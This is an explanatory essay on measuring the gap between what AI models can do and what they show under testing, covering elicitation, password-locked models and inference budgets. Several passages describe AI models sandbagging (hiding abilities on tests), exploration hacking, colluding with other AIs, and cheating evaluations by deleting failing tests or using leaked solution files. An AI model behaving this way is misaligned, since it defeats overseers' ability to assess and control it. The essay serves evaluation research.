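# Measuring the Gap Between What an AI System Can Do and What It Does

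## What it means for an AI system to have an ability it does not use

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system, and governments use them to assess its risks. But a test shows only what a system did under one set of conditions, and the same system may do considerably more under others. People who use a system at work may also ask for only part of what it could do. Anyone who wants to measure this gap must first define what it means for a system to have an ability it does not use.

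The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a simulated computer network called The Last Ones. A model has to attack the network in 32 steps to reach a final objective, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's 2026 article *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could complete the exercise until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. If AISI had stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens, the limit it had used in earlier work on narrower tasks, it would have recorded only failures. Would it have been right to report that the models lacked the ability?

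### Models, systems and the terms for what they do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. The weights turn a sequence of tokens into a score for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The text that a user or another program supplies is the prompt. Tools are outside programs, such as a command line or a web browser, that the model operates by writing instructions to them. A model that works through a task in many such steps is an agent. Using a model in these ways does not change its weights. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen body of material. Reinforcement learning also changes them, as the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

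"The model" can therefore mean the weights alone or the weights together with everything around them, and the two can have different abilities. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare this to a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and box together may survive a fall. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same point about a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it. From here on, "model" means the weights, and "deployed system" means the weights plus their tools, permissions and limits. In AISI's exercise, the model stayed the same while the deployed system changed, so it is consistent to say that the model had an ability the deployed system could not show.

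Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, judged against some standard of success. Possessed capability is the best performance a system reaches on a class of tasks under a stated elicitation budget. Elicitation is the deliberate effort to bring out that best performance through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. The elicitation budget is the methods, computation, data and labour the evaluator may use. Some untried method might always do better, so a figure for possessed capability is a lower-bound estimate. Exercised capability is the performance the same system shows under default test conditions or in actual use, and anyone who reports it has to specify which. Further training raises the question of whether the system is still the same one. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if very little fine-tuning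 brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Predicting behaviour requires knowing both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which may do badly at a task that calls for persuasion. The paper also found that predictions of success improved when propensities were included.

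Evaluators often express an AI agent's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks, which are largely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

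The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent itself works, which is usually several times less. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks of similar length can differ widely. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so an exercise like The Last Ones is beyond the range they can measure reliably.

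### When a failure counts against an ability

Linguists and psychologists have long separated competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. A student who knows the material may fail an exam from nerves, and one who does not know it may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define the two terms without assuming that a language model knows things as a student does. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. They argue that researchers are too quick to infer incompetence from a language model's failure, without asking what else might have caused it.

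Sometimes a model has an ability but fails a test of it because the test also requires another skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf describe, asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. This comparison often gave better results, because judging grammar is a separate skill from following it. In other cases the obstacle is inside the network. Small models trained on a form of addition have learned a general method and still failed on unfamiliar sums, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

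The Last Ones illustrates a simpler obstacle, which Millière and Rathkopf call a test-time computational bottleneck, where the model has too little computation to finish. They liken it to doing a sum in one's head instead of on paper. They demonstrated it with an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated passes before it answers. The model had to fill a blank in a sentence about someone who made mini lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but had to get larger jars because the blank was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few passes and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The weights and the sentence stayed the same. By this reasoning, a failure at 2.5 million tokens is no evidence of incompetence if the same model succeeds at 30 million.

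That seems right, but it depends on what counts as "fair". Millière and Rathkopf call conditions fair when the mechanisms behind the competence can operate without outside impediment. One could object that working within a budget is part of being good at the job, since nobody would hire a security tester who needed ten years per network. Whether a budget is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, point out that results at high budgets are informative about what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, and results at low budgets about misuse by people with less to spend. A budget of 30 million tokens is fair if the evaluator is asking about the well-resourced attacker.

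### When a success counts in its favour

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a system has a capacity. Harding and Sharadin illustrate why passing is not enough with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any given text, including a correct proof, but nobody would conclude from this that it can do mathematics.

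Even reliable success can mislead. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and much of its success came from rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. On examples built to defeat those rules, its performance fell. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it is not enough for a model to succeed reliably under some conditions. It has to succeed at the thing in question, and not at something else that happens to give the same answers. Their analysis, lightly paraphrased, runs as follows:

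A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across test cases when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

The background conditions cover the prompt, the tools and how a program picks tokens from the model's scores. As shorthand for the clause about explanation, Harding and Sharadin speak of the model "trying", by which they imply no will or intention. They also propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when something in the prompt that matters to X changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gives the right answer to 23 + 34, but it would give the same answer to 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add. The evaluator discards such cases and looks for any set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

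On this analysis, the models that completed The Last Ones had the ability all along. The analysis requires only that trying leads to success under some background conditions, and a budget of 30 million tokens can be one of them. Luck is an unlikely explanation for getting through 32 steps of an attack. It is harder to show that the models were reliable across test cases, as the analysis also requires, because The Last Ones is a single exercise. Completing it is good evidence that a model can complete that exercise, but weaker evidence that it can attack networks of similar size in general.

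An evaluator can also mistake memory for skill. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built with METR, models rebuild existing programs without access to the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. But the toolkit is open source, and its code may well have been in the model's training data. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on several programs that passed its screen for memorisation and failed on programs that showed signs of it. So recall probably does not explain the results as a whole, though it may have helped.

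The hardest case for the analysis is a model that never tries. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs according to people's preferences, to stop models from producing hate speech and other harmful material. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the underlying ability intact and changes how often the model tries, since modest further training undoes the effect and certain prompts bypass it. If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could produce an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would sound wrong to say that it can. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some route to the act be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

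Under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, by contrast, a model is still competent at producing hate speech if the mechanism for doing so is intact in the network, however well training suppresses it. Which definition to prefer depends on who has access to the weights. Someone who can only type prompts is concerned with what the model might output, while someone who can retrain the model should also worry about any mechanism left inside it.

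### Ability as a matter of degree

Both accounts push towards a yes or a no, and evaluators usually need more than that. Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, properties defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and one glass can be more fragile than another. For an AI system they write the disposition as a conditional probability,

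p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest, π stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ for the properties of the system. To measure a disposition, the evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. Some features in π are demands, which make the behaviour harder: the number of digits in a sum, or the number of vulnerabilities an attacker must chain together. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands. Other features are incentives, such as a prompt that presents a harmful act as justified, or signs that someone is monitoring the system. A propensity is a disposition that varies with these.

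In the opening case, v is completing the exercise, θ is the same at both budgets, and the token budget is part of π. The budget isn't quite a demand or an incentive, but Voudouris and colleagues allow for other features, such as the time for deliberation and the tools available. The failure and the success are then two points on one surface, which gives the probability of success for each attack length and token budget. An evaluator can estimate that probability instead of asking whether the model "really" has the ability. This is the most useful of the three accounts for an evaluator, but it also takes the most work to apply, because it requires many tests across a range of conditions and because, as Voudouris and colleagues concede, nobody yet has a good theory of which features make a task hard for a language model.

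By this standard, most existing tests fall short. Voudouris and colleagues argue that an average score on a mathematics benchmark is like a temperature measured by people with no theory of heat. To measure the temperature of a cup of tea, these people dip in marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. They note whether the liquids pass their marks, the chocolate melts and the people flinch. If five of the eight indicators respond, they record a temperature of 62.5%. This figure rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which objects they happened to use, and it cannot be extended to temperatures outside the range of those objects.

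Item response theory, a common statistical refinement, gives each system an ability a and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form, it sets the probability of success at exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b)). But when researchers estimate both numbers from the same table of results, difficulty still depends on which systems were tested. A "difficult" question is one that many of them got wrong, and adding a stronger system to the table changes the difficulties. METR's time horizon avoids this dependence by basing a task's difficulty on how long it takes people. However, human time is only a proxy for what makes a task hard for a model, as AISI cautions about its own use of it.

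Voudouris and colleagues also object to relying on a single elicited success. Someone who tries hundreds of prompts until one produces a dangerous output has explored a tiny, specially selected part of π, and has not learned how the system would behave elsewhere. This is a fair objection to treating the output as a measure of propensity. It has less force against possessed capability, which concerns only how well the system can do under stated conditions. One success shows part of what the system can do, provided that it was not a fluke. To guard against flukes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five independent runs solve it.

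An evaluator can therefore establish only what a system can do under particular conditions. Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps: specify the system, propose which features of the situation matter, put those features on a scale before testing, and map how the probability of the behaviour changes along that scale. For abilities too dangerous to test directly, they suggest measuring performance on harmless tasks that share the same structure and extrapolating from the results. The result is a statement such as "these weights, with these tools and up to this many tokens, succeed at this rate on tasks of this difficulty". Saying without qualification that the model cannot do something would require evidence about every condition, which no test provides.

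### Why an ability goes unused

If a model could carry out an attack like the one in The Last Ones but does not, there are at least six possible explanations. A low score or an uneventful record of use is compatible with all of them.

- The budget ran out. The model was making progress when it reached a limit on tokens, time or money. Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks allow spending of only about $1 to $10 on tasks that may take a person weeks; the toolkit in MirrorCode cost $251.
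- Nobody asked. A user who wants a summary of a server log will not find out whether the model could have broken into the server.
- The deployed system lacked a permission or a tool. Without network access a model can at most describe an attack.
- The model refused. Its training made it decline requests of this kind, although a different prompt or a little fine-tuning might get an attempt.
- The model concealed the ability, performing below it on a test in a way that hides it, which researchers call sandbagging.
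- Training redirected or removed the ability. The model may have come to favour other methods and seldom use this one, or the mechanism may have gone.

The budget, the request and the permission are all part of π, and an evaluator can change them without changing the weights. Refusal and concealment are harder to classify. They depend on incentives, on who is asking or on whether the situation looks like a test, but this sensitivity comes from training and is part of θ. A better prompt may overcome it, or it may take further training. If training has removed the ability altogether, no prompt will restore it, and fine-tuning that appears to recover it may have taught it again.

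## Finding out what a system can do: prompts, tools and further training

GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of computer security tasks. Another team, Project Naptime, then ran the same model in a new scaffold, the program that gives a model instructions, runs its tools and returns the results. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% over several. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that an evaluation can never set an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

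An evaluator can still raise the lower bound as far as the available effort allows, and report what that effort was. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist that the institute wrote for its own researchers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, draws on the protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and adds working figures for outside evaluators.

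### The claim, the budget and the baseline

The evaluator begins with a claim precise enough to test, such as that a model can exploit buffer overflows in small programs when it has a debugger. The elicitation budget, like the token budget, depends on which attacker the evaluator is considering, and AISI notes that attackers differ in skill and knowledge as well as in computation. An afternoon of prompting might represent a curious amateur, while testing a claim about a well-funded group takes weeks of skilled work and probably fine-tuning. The International Network also recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the planned experiments before work on the model starts. Without it, an evaluator who hopes for a low score can stop trying early.

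Next, the evaluator divides the test items into three non-overlapping sets. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items is for trying things by hand. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, is for comparing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20–30% stays unseen until the end. These shares are a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark does not need most of its items for tuning. The split guards against overfitting. If someone tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score partly reflects luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Test answers can also leak into the prompts or fine-tuning examples, and a high score may then reflect memory.

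The baseline is the model's score with a plain prompt and default settings. The evaluator runs each item several times because outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from token choice. The record should include the reasoning effort, the state of any safeguards and the company that served the model. The company matters because providers may offer the same model with a shorter context or with its weights rounded to save memory, and a faulty configuration can worsen performance without any visible error. The network therefore advises checking results on the exploratory set against the developer's published scores. An evaluator who skips this step may later fix a faulty set-up and wrongly attribute the improvement to elicitation.

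### Prompts first, training last

The evaluator starts with the prompt because it is the easiest thing to change. They read transcripts of failed runs, revise the prompt, rerun the tuning set and record what changed, why, and with what effect. Typical changes are clearer instructions, worked examples, a request to reason step by step and advice on splitting the task into parts. The wording may differ between models, because a prompt that suits one may be a poor test of another, but the scoring has to be the same for all of them.

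Some failures provide almost no evidence about ability, such as when the model refuses, a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, or a correct answer is in the wrong format. A fix for any of these will usually work on every task. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, there may be no obvious fix, and the evaluator should count the failure after making a fair effort to fix it on the tuning set. Changes that help on some tasks and hurt on others are harder to handle. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens before it finishes. The evaluator has to settle such trade-offs on the tuning set, because adjusting them item by item on the evaluation set would make the evaluator's knowledge of the answers part of the system.

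The evaluator can then give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and sometimes internet access. A scaffold can also have the model revise its own work, generate several answers and pick the best, or run several copies that criticise one another. With these additions, the evaluator is measuring a deployed system, not the weights alone. According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. More tools also give the model more ways to cheat. It may look up the benchmark's answers online, delete a test that its code fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators guard against this by isolating the environment, cutting off the internet where the task does not need it, and reading the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones.

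Fine-tuning comes last because it needs access to the weights or a training service, as well as good examples or a reliable way to score answers. The evaluator then freezes the whole configuration and runs the evaluation set. If the score is far below the tuning-set score, the elicitation has probably overfitted. AISI has its researchers report failed techniques too, which saves colleagues from repeating them and shows how much effort went into elicitation.

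### Revealing an ability or teaching it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) holds that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. Telling a model to act as a professional translator from French is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Fine-tuning can also supply the capability, and this is harder to detect because the evaluator cannot read what the training has put into the weights.

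*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases the distinction on what the model could already produce in practice. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can reach with a finite amount of sampling, search and training. The limit is needed because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so almost any output is possible in principle. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one when it enlarges the set. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only in many samples, and others, at the edge of what the model can reach, require a series of individually unlikely steps.

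They show how far training can go without adding anything new. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best result under that penalty is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where p₀ is the original probability of response y to prompt x, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of right against wrong by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A right answer that was a thousand times less likely than the model's favourite wrong one ends up 22 times more likely. The score could leap from near zero to near perfect, though the training has only reweighted answers the model could already give. An answer that started out a million times less likely would still lose, by about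 45 to one.

So neither a large gain nor the type of training shows whether a model gained a new ability or already had it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, can add a new ability if the examples come from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning may only amplify an existing one. A direct check is to sample the model many times before the further training and see whether the right answer ever appears. The result depends on how many samples count as "practical". Li and Liu accept that accessible support is relative to a computing budget and offer no single way to estimate it. The evaluator therefore has to set the number of samples in the elicitation budget before seeing the results.

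Another approach is to measure how much information the model had to take in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this, excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term adds up the model's loss on each of the n training examples, using the weights θᵢ₋₁ from just before it trained on that example. The loss ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer y to input x using the model's predictions. That is one bit if the model gave the right answer a probability of a half, and about ten if it gave it one in a thousand. The second term is the total loss on n new examples with the final weights θ*. The difference is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples. With random labels, the difference is about zero however long the training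 lasts, because nothing in them carries over to new examples.

Suppose that encoding each right answer using a model takes 2 bits before training and 0.1 bits after it. If a single example brings this down to 0.1 bits, the EDL is 1.9 bits, no matter how many more examples follow. This suggests that the model already had the ability. If the number of bits falls evenly over 100 examples, the EDL is about 95 bits, which suggests that training taught the model the ability.

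One example can unlock a broad skill if the model already has it. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already do all three, one example shows it which is wanted. Teaching a skill with many separate parts can take many more examples. If a task involves 100 concepts and each training example illustrates one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all. In Donoway and colleagues' model of this case, the information gained per example rises as coverage nears completion, and then tails off. They also warn that models learn an answer format within a few examples, and the sudden jump in score can look as if training has revealed an existing ability, so the evaluator should score only the answer itself.

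These are idealised models of learning, and EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons hold only when the method stays fixed. The experiments support the same conclusion. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the ability is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions a large model may have, recovered up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a complex new skill.

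Two further checks need no information theory. The first is whether training on one subject improves performance in another. If training on algebra problems also restores geometry, the examples cannot have taught the geometry. The second is whether the model ends up better than whoever supplied its examples, since the extra ability must have come from somewhere else. A positive result on either check is more informative than a negative one. A gain confined to algebra might mean that training taught algebra, or that it revealed an existing ability in algebra and left one in geometry hidden.

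### Experiments with a known answer

To test whether elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models. They trained models with about seven billion parameters, from the Deepseek and Mistral families, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The datasets ranged from 3,726 to 15,439 problems, with separate portions for locking, unlocking and final testing.

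A handful of good demonstrations usually sufficed. On the three tasks that call for long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. A plausible reason is that a full solution gives the model much more information than a letter from A to D, which carries at most two bits. On code and mathematics, the model's answers were correct nearly as often as with the password. On explaining errors, performance fell well short of the level with the password when the demonstrations were reference explanations, but came very close when they were in the style the model had learned to use with the password. The quality of the examples and how easily the model can imitate them therefore both limit what fine-tuning reveals.

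The team also used demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, which by the check above shows that they already had some of the ability. But they often remained far below their own hidden level, so weak demonstrations can leave much of an ability hidden. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

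The gains carried over further than expected. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, examples of one helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. Results varied across MMLU subjects. But training on subjects that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on harmless tasks, where the model is unlikely to hold back, may therefore learn little about what the model can do on dangerous ones.

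When the team could judge answers but had no demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the team trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics with models that imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the training had few correct solutions to reward. In Li and Liu's formula, a reward can multiply the odds of a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

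A lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow and easy to break, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models of 18 million parameters from scratch with the lock already in place, on a made-up task of applying simple functions in sequence. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data. This offers some reassurance, but only limited, because a natural failure may depend on context in more complicated ways than the presence of a password. The team had also trained most of its models specifically to do well on the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover.

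Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues set a harder test in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built a tougher kind using circuit breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal states when the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model and steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the tougher kind. Combining techniques helped, but they recommend fine-tuning when evaluators have the access it requires. Their results also suggest that even complete failure under prompting is weak evidence of inability, especially on tasks that need long answers.

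### From the test to the deployed system

Safety decisions often rest on a stronger claim, that a deployed system will do nothing worse than what evaluators got it to do. This seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who deny that evaluations can set upper bounds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defends a conditional version of the claim, for a single deployment whose model and surroundings stay fixed. The developer picks a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a coding model inserts into company software each month, and builds a test task that resembles it. Evaluators elicit the best performance they can on the task and extrapolate from it to the deployment.

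To set the bound for misuse, a team of testers stands in for the people who might abuse the system. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outmatch the lone terrorists who might try, so the terrorists are unlikely to achieve anything the contractors cannot. If better scaffolds appear, the developer can repeat the test. The method fails once the weights are public, because no team can stand in for every researcher who might improve the model over the following years. Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers who steal the weights are in much the same position as the evaluators, and that evaluators might not match a state's resources even without a theft.

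It is harder to cover the model itself, which might perform worse in a test than it would in use. Here the evaluator fine-tunes the model on some dangerous tasks, tests it on others, and treats the result as the worst the original could do. Redwood Research breaks the argument into steps:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
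3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

The first step can fail unless there are many tasks. Suppose the evaluator splits ten dangerous tasks at random into two groups of five, and the only one that involves colluding with other AI systems lands in the test group. Training would then have no effect on a model that held back only on collusion. Making the two groups more alike doesn't solve the problem, because the training may then teach the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

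The second step assumes that the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers can recognise the best the model can do. This assumption gets weaker as models overtake the experts who grade them. Models may also work in ways no human would think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did, and training them to copy the humans might have made them worse.

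The password experiments best support the third step, since they show fine-tuning removing underperformance that researchers had deliberately trained into models. But demonstrations are expensive, and a few may not be enough. If the model underperforms only rarely, this may affect the training loss too little for training to correct it. Reinforcement learning can fail through what researchers call exploration hacking, in which a model never tries a good strategy and so is never rewarded for it. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to attempt and checking that it does so, but this works only if someone can think of the strategy. Experiments with artificial locks can confirm recovery only up to a level of performance that the researchers have already seen, so they cannot settle the hardest cases. The bound is therefore more convincing for skills that experts can demonstrate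 well than for skills in which the model may surpass them.

### What published studies test

Most published evaluations fall far short of this level of effort, or at least do not report it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used an AI model to narrow 112,303 candidates to 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.

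The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older, although many of these papers named only "ChatGPT", so the version the audit assigned them is a guess.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the test date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Assuming a one-year delay for the undated papers lowers the overall median to 3.83. Many of those tests may therefore have been run earlier than the audit assumed, when the models were less out of date. Still, the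 delay before publication adds to the gap by the time anyone reads the paper.

Papers can also test a model badly, which is a separate fault from testing an old one. The audit's evidence on this is mostly about what papers leave out. Of those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% said in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% said so in the abstract. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that could use tools reported whether the models had any. A paper that omits these details may still have used the best settings, but readers can't tell whether a poor result is due to the model or the way it was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting such details.

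One illustration of how much the settings could matter starts from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and applies nine successive downgrades, ending at 9.9%. The final figure warrants caution because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. By a strict count, 8.9% of the papers in fields where one would expect a human comparison failed in every respect: they tested a model at least 12 points behind, left out or skimped on elicitation, and generalised to AI as a whole without comparing it with people. A looser definition raises the share to 36.8%. The audit found no clear difference between negative and positive papers in how outdated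 their models were. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model and a serious attempt at elicitation.

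## How much computation a test must allow

Published evaluations often don't report how much computation the model could use. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources describing tests on the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token limit. A score at one budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as the results on The Last Ones showed. To find out how much more it could do, an evaluator has to measure performance over a range of budgets.

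### Drawing the curve

This does not take a separate test for every budget. The evaluator can set one high limit, let each run continue until it succeeds or reaches the limit, and note when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for run i as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where t is the budget, sᵢ is the run's best score (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The average over all runs is the performance curve. Suppose three runs out of ten succeed, after 1, 4 and 20 million tokens. The curve then rises to 10% at 1 million, 20% at 4 million and 30% at 20 million. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 2.5 million would have reported 10%.

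A curve drawn this way cannot fall, because a success at one budget also counts at every higher budget. One reason to accept this is that a model with a longer allowance can always reproduce a shorter chain of reasoning, as *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out. In practice, however, models sometimes reach a good answer and then spoil it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The curve therefore shows what a model can reach if someone recognises the right answer when it appears.

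Scores at the low end of the curve can also be misleading. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) notes that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and recommends telling agents their budget in advance. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may spend the first two million exploring, so its score at that point may understate what it would do with a budget of two million.

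Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling covers the same distance. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A straight line on such a plot means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the budget by the same factor. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the line through individual tasks. The curve for one task is roughly S-shaped, with almost no successes below a certain number of tokens and a steep rise above it. The rise comes at different budgets for different tasks, so the average over many tasks looks smooth.

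A model that uses more tokens does not necessarily perform better. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *DecompGym* (2026) also warns that providers count cached text and hidden reasoning differently, so cost in money may be a better scale for comparing models from different companies.

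### The AI Security Institute's study

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six took the same five benchmarks in the same simple scaffold. The team made three changes to the usual way of running such tests:

- Larger budgets. Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
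- Context compaction. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part, so that the run could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once.
- Resubmission. The model could submit up to 999 answers. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

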